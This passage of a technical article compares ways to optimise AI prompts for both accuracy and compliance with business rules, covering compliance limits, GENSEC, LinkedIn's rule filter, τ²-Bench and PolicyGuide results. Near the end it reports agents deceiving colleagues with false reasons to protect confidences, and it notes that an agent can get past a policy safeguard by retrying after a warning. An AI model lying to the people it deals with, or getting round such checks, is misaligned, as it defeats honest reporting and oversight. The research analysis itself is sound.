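The prompts differ greatly in correctness on each question, but averaging cancels out those differences and leaves the difference in compliance. In Gao and colleagues' data, the maths results were more like the first two rows and the IFBench results more like the last two.

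In a joint search, the compliance score would then separate good prompts from bad ones fairly reliably, while differences in correctness would be mostly noise. The optimiser could steadily improve compliance while correctness drifted at random. The resulting Pareto front might seem to show a trade-off when the prompts that scored highest on correctness did so by chance.

Correctness and compliance may also need different training items. Gao and colleagues' method trains on the few items where prompts differ most. With two maths problems, it raised accuracy on a later year's competition from 47.0% to 54.0%. On IFBench, similar filtering hurt performance, and the best result came from using all 64 training items. An operator could therefore use a small, selected set of questions for correctness feedback and a broad set for compliance feedback, though nobody seems to have tested this combination.

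The prompt behind the 7-point gain in maths tells the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts. That may help with a competition problem, but it would break a JSON-only rule in every answer, so a joint search would face a conflict between correctness and compliance.

The contrast between maths and IFBench won't hold for every task or requirement. On HotpotQA, Han and Kim's optimisers more than doubled exact match, so some change in wording must have helped with many questions at once. A rule like UNANSWERABLE, which applies to few questions and can hurt on the rest, may behave more like the maths problems. An operator can check before paying for a full search by writing a dozen varied prompts, running each several times on the same items, and seeing whether the prompts differ on each score by more than the noise.

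## When should compliance be a fixed limit instead of a score to trade?

An operator should trade a requirement against accuracy if some gain in correct answers would make up for breaking it more often. If no gain would, the requirement needs a fixed limit. Tone and length can usually be traded. Most operators would accept a prompt that lets some answers run to 25 words instead of 20 if it produced many more correct answers. A refund policy or a ban on revealing other customers' data needs a fixed limit, because a customer whose address leaks gains nothing from another customer's correct answer. The choice can also depend on the setting. A 20-word maximum can be traded on a web page, but it should be a fixed limit on a display that cuts off the 21st word.

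An operator who fixes a compliance limit in advance decides before seeing how much accuracy a looser limit would allow. With six extra points of accuracy in view, it is easy to accept a prompt that breaks the rules slightly more often, and to do the same again after the next search. There is still a reasonable case for trading even the rules. No model follows an instruction every time, so a 99% limit already allows some violations, and the operator might as well decide openly what each one is worth. A limit also rejects a prompt that misses it by a tenth of a point, however accurate that prompt is.

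The argument for a fixed limit is that some harms can't sensibly be traded for accuracy, and they often fall on people who had no say in the trade. But with a limit alone, compliance above the required level doesn't count in a prompt's favour. If two prompts protect private data in 99.0% and 99.9% of cases and the limit is 99%, the more accurate prompt wins, even if it is only a fraction of a point more accurate and leaks ten times as often. An operator can avoid this by using the limit to remove unacceptable prompts, then comparing the rest on both accuracy and compliance.

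### Applying a limit to the six prompts

With a minimum compliance score $t$, the operator looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} C(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad K(p) \ge t.$$

In the six-prompt example, the choice depends on $t$ as follows:

| Minimum compliance $t$ | Selected prompt | Correctness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or less | P1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| above 0.70, up to 0.79 | P2 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
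| above 0.79, up to 0.95 | P4 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| above 0.95 | none | – | – |

A compliance limit of 0.75 selects P2, which no weighted sum could select. As the limit rises, the choice changes in jumps. Raising the limit from 0.75 to 0.79 doesn't reduce correctness, but raising it to 0.80 reduces correctness by 8 points.

A limit on average compliance can let through the failure it was meant to prevent. The earlier prompt under which the model never writes UNANSWERABLE averages 0.75 over the four requirements, so it would pass a limit of 0.75. Each rule that matters therefore needs its own limit, $K_r(p) \ge t_r$, where $K_r$ is the pass rate for rule $r$. The company could require a 95% pass rate on the abstention rule and leave answer length as a score to trade.

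P2 scored 0.79 for compliance on only 150 items, so its true compliance could easily be below the limit of 0.75. A cautious operator would have to choose P4 or test P2 on more items. If P2's score stayed at 0.79, the operator would need about 280 items in total to be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

Strict limits need even more testing. If the model passes all 150 tests that involve a privacy rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2%. With only 15 such tests, it could be as high as 18%. To establish 99% compliance at 95% confidence, the operator needs about 300 such tests with no failures. An ordinary sample of customer questions will rarely contain that many, so the operator will probably have to write them.

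### Before the search or after it?

An operator can apply the limit during the search or when choosing from the finished front. Both give the same result for a given set of tested prompts, because the most accurate prompt that meets the limit is on the front, apart from ties. Any prompt that dominated it would also meet the limit and be at least as accurate. Each prompt on the front is also the right choice for some value of the limit $t$.

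Waiting to set the limit until the front is available lets the operator see how much correctness the limit gives up. An operator who asked for 0.80 because it was a round number would see that accepting 0.79 gains 8 points of correctness. That is a good reason to lower the limit if it is only a preference. But if the limit is a rule, the operator should write it down before looking at the front, to avoid the temptation described above.

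Applying the limit during the search lets the optimiser stop testing prompts that clearly fail, but it may discard useful parents. With a limit of 0.75, the optimiser would discard P1, although a child of P1 might keep its accuracy and fix its compliance. A sensible compromise is to let prompts below the limit serve as parents but never return one as the winner.

### Finding the best permitted prompt with few tests

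Li and colleagues, whose bandit methods for recovering a front came up earlier, also studied how to find the best prompt above a limit on a fixed test budget. Their method, GENSEC, starts with a set of finished prompts and repeats four steps until one is left:

1. Test the remaining prompts on more items.
2. Estimate both scores for each prompt.
3. Rank the prompts that seem to meet the limit by their main score. Below them, rank the others by how close they come to the limit.
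4. Keep the top of the list and drop the rest.

One version estimates each prompt's scores only from its own tests. Another trains a small neural network to predict scores from a numerical summary of the prompt's text, so testing one prompt also provides information about similar ones. The baseline, uniform testing, gives every prompt the same number of tests.

The experiment used prompts for summarising news articles. The main score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the limit was on brevity. If the selected prompt missed the limit, it scored zero. These are the averages over 20 runs, with 100 prompts and a budget of 10 tests per prompt:

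| Dataset and model | Uniform testing | GENSEC, separate estimates | GENSEC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Gemma 7B | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| XSum, Llama 3 8B | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.157 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 8B | 0.018 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Gemma 7B | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.072 |

Uniform testing did badly in three of the four settings, probably because most of the prompts it selected missed the limit. With 100 prompts and only 10 tests each, some prompts that are too wordy will pass by luck. Longer summaries tend to overlap more with the reference, so these prompts also tend to have the best main scores, and the final choice favours them. The same could happen with correctness and compliance wherever the two conflict. GENSEC keeps testing the leading prompts, so a lucky result is less likely to last. It still mostly failed with Gemma on CNN/DailyMail, although it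 did much better there with only 30 or 50 prompts to choose from.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of choosing the wrong prompt, assuming that scores depend linearly on known features of the prompts. It depends on a gap for each prompt $p$ other than the best permitted one, $p^*$:

$$\Delta(p) = \min\big\{\max\big(t - K(p),\; C(p^*) - C(p)\big),\; K(p^*) - t\big\}.$$

The first part measures how far $p$ falls below the limit or falls short on correctness, whichever is larger. The second part measures how far the best permitted prompt is above the limit. The number of tests needed for a given guarantee grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. In the six-prompt example, the smallest gap is 0.04 when $t = 0.75$. When $t = 0.78$, P2 is still the right choice, but it is only 0.01 above the limit, so the same guarantee takes about 16 times as many tests.

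The experiment is a weak guide to business rules for two reasons. It measured brevity, which is easier to measure than most forms of compliance. It also accepted any prompt that reached 90% of the limit. With a limit of 0.75, that would let in any prompt above 0.675, including P1 and P5, which the limit is supposed to exclude.

### Rules as a filter at LinkedIn

LinkedIn treats compliance as a fixed limit in a working product. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that writes a population of prompts from the business rules, keeps the best ones, blends pairs of them and makes small changes to the results. If a prompt violates a business rule, the optimiser either removes it or gives it a fitness of zero, however accurate it is.

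In a small offline test on 30 support requests, the optimiser had to improve a prompt that decides whether to search the help articles or pass the customer to a consultant. After two generations, average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 68.0%, and the best prompt went from 20 correct decisions to 22. LinkedIn then compared the whole new system with the old one on live traffic for two weeks:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
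|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without staff | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without staff | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Requests sent to the right team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

These are large gains, but the new system also changed how the agent retrieves help articles and how LinkedIn evaluates and releases updates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the optimiser without the rule filter. They report that customer satisfaction and moderation incidents did not get worse, but they give no rate of compliance with the business rules, so we can't tell whether cancellations completed without staff followed the cancellation policy.

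Wang and colleagues write that filtering preserves the required behaviour "by construction", but that is true only if the filter tests the model's outputs on enough cases. The published pseudocode has no separate step for the rules. A filter that checked only the prompts would miss the kind of failure Han and Kim found, where a rule stayed in the prompt but the outputs broke it.

If every prompt that breaks a rule gets zero fitness, a prompt that breaks it once in a thousand outputs also scores the same as one that breaks it every time. When every prompt in the first generation breaks a rule, they all score zero, and the optimiser has no basis for selecting among them. GENSEC's ranking avoids this by preferring the failing prompts closest to the limit.

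### When refusing is the right answer

Another option is to write the rule into the definition of a correct answer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking, on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent gets a written policy and talks to a simulated customer, and the benchmark then checks the result, for instance the final state of the database. If the customer asks for a change that the policy forbids, the agent solves the task by refusing.

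How strongly the score rewards refusing depends on the mix of tasks, as with the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. In the airline set, 24 of 50 tasks require a refusal. In the retail set, only 7 of 114 do, so a prompt that fails all seven loses just 6 points. An operator who cares about those refusals would need a separate limit for them.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, report the two kinds of task separately for GPT-5.4 with different safeguards. ToolGuard uses fixed code to block forbidden actions. PolicyGuard has a second model check each proposed change to an account. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flow chart, and before each reply a second model works out which step comes next and tells the agent. These are the success rates on the airline tasks:

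| Safeguard | Must refuse | Must act | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 100.0% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

ToolGuard raised the score on refusals by 10 points but lowered the score on permitted changes by 22. PolicyGuide improved both. A fixed minimum of 95% on refusals would select PolicyGuide, while a minimum of 99% would select PolicyGuard, which scored 14 points lower than PolicyGuide on tasks where the agent must act. But PolicyGuide failed to refuse in only two of 96 attempts, so these results can't establish which of the two refuses more reliably.

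For a rule, it also matters whether the agent gets a task right every time. Kang and colleagues ran each task four times. Without a safeguard, the agent refused correctly in 86.5% of attempts at must-refuse tasks, but it refused correctly in all four attempts on only 75.0% of those tasks.

PolicyGuide is not a hard limit either, because it intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. An agent that ignores the warning and immediately tries again will succeed. PolicyGuide also adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation. If a rule is simple enough to write as code, such as a maximum refund, the operator can enforce it in the payment system, where no rewording of the prompt can break it.

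### Why a ranking of models doesn't measure the trade-off

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 models as agents on 555 business tasks, 165 of which prohibit something, such as calling a certain tool or changing a protected record. On those 165 tasks, the models obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in 66.8%. Most failures therefore came from not doing the permitted work properly rather than from breaking a prohibition.

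The most compliant model, Nemotron Super 3 120B, avoided everything prohibited on 95.2% of the 165 tasks but ranked 14th for overall success, at 65.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked first, with 83.6% success and 92.1% compliance. The data don't support the conclusion that Nemotron's compliance causes it to leave more tasks unfinished, and Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

A model can avoid forbidden actions by doing very little. Nemotron Super made the fewest tool calls of any model, about two per task, and had the most failures from missing or wrong actions. The compliance gap between it and Gemini is only five tasks out of 165, and each model was run only once. The two least compliant models, both at 84.8%, tied for last on success, so from those two alone, compliance and success would seem to be correlated.

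Even a clear pattern across models would not show the operator what happens to one model when its prompt changes. Suppose that with one prompt, a weak model scores 60% for completion and 85% for compliance, and with a second prompt it scores 65% and 80%. A strong model scores 80% and 95% with the first prompt, and 85% and 90% with the second. The strong model is better on both scores, so comparing the models suggests no trade-off. Yet with either model, switching to the second prompt gains 5 points of completion and loses 5 of compliance. The reverse could just as easily happen, with a trade-off between models but none between prompts.

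### Changing the prompt and keeping the model

Kang and colleagues made one comparison of the right kind. They put PolicyGuide's flow chart into the agent's own prompt and removed the second model. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four attempts:

| Tasks | Ordinary prompt | Flow chart in the prompt | Full PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, must refuse (24) | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
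| Airline, must act (26) | 19.2% | 15.4% | 34.6% |
| Retail, must refuse (4) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Retail, must act (36) | 55.6% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Telecom, must refuse (21) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Telecom, must act (19) | 5.3% | 5.3% | 68.4% |

The apparent trade-off on airline tasks consists of two more refusals and one fewer completed change. On telecom tasks, refusals improved with no loss of completed work. On retail tasks, the longer prompt greatly reduced completed work without improving refusals, so an operator would reject it. The full system did better on every row, which suggests that much of the loss came from interference rather than a direct conflict between policy and service.

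In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to refuse requests for confidential information and measured completion on ordinary customer questions. They tested nine models, all now old, in single exchanges and in longer conversations. With the standard prompt, the models almost never refused confidential requests. With the added instruction, refusal rates ranged from 1.7% to 62.9%. Completion fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Averaged over all nine models, it fell by 0.8 points in single exchanges and 2.5 points in conversations.

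The loss in task completion had little to do with the gain in privacy, although Huang and colleagues call this a clear trade-off. In single exchanges, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose the most, from zero to 62.9%, while its completion rate stayed at 8.5%. In conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate rose about 23 points and its completion rate fell 11 points, while Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose 6 points and its refusal rate barely rose. Even the best refusal rate was too low to meet any serious limit on privacy, so an operator of these models would have needed a safeguard outside the prompt.

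Newer models can respond much more strongly to wording. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had agents assign work in a simulated company. Two employees had each confided that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him, and the other agents kept asking for reasons. With no instruction about confidentiality, agents running on seven open-weight models revealed the private reason 71% of the time. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%.

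A limit of 95% on privacy would therefore select the strong instruction. But in the main version of the test, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that their user was better suited to the other task. Most runs also ended without a valid assignment, though the stronger privacy wording may not be the cause, since both users wanted the same task. An operator who sets a limit on privacy alone could select a prompt that leads agents to keep secrets by lying, and would need a separate check on honesty to notice.
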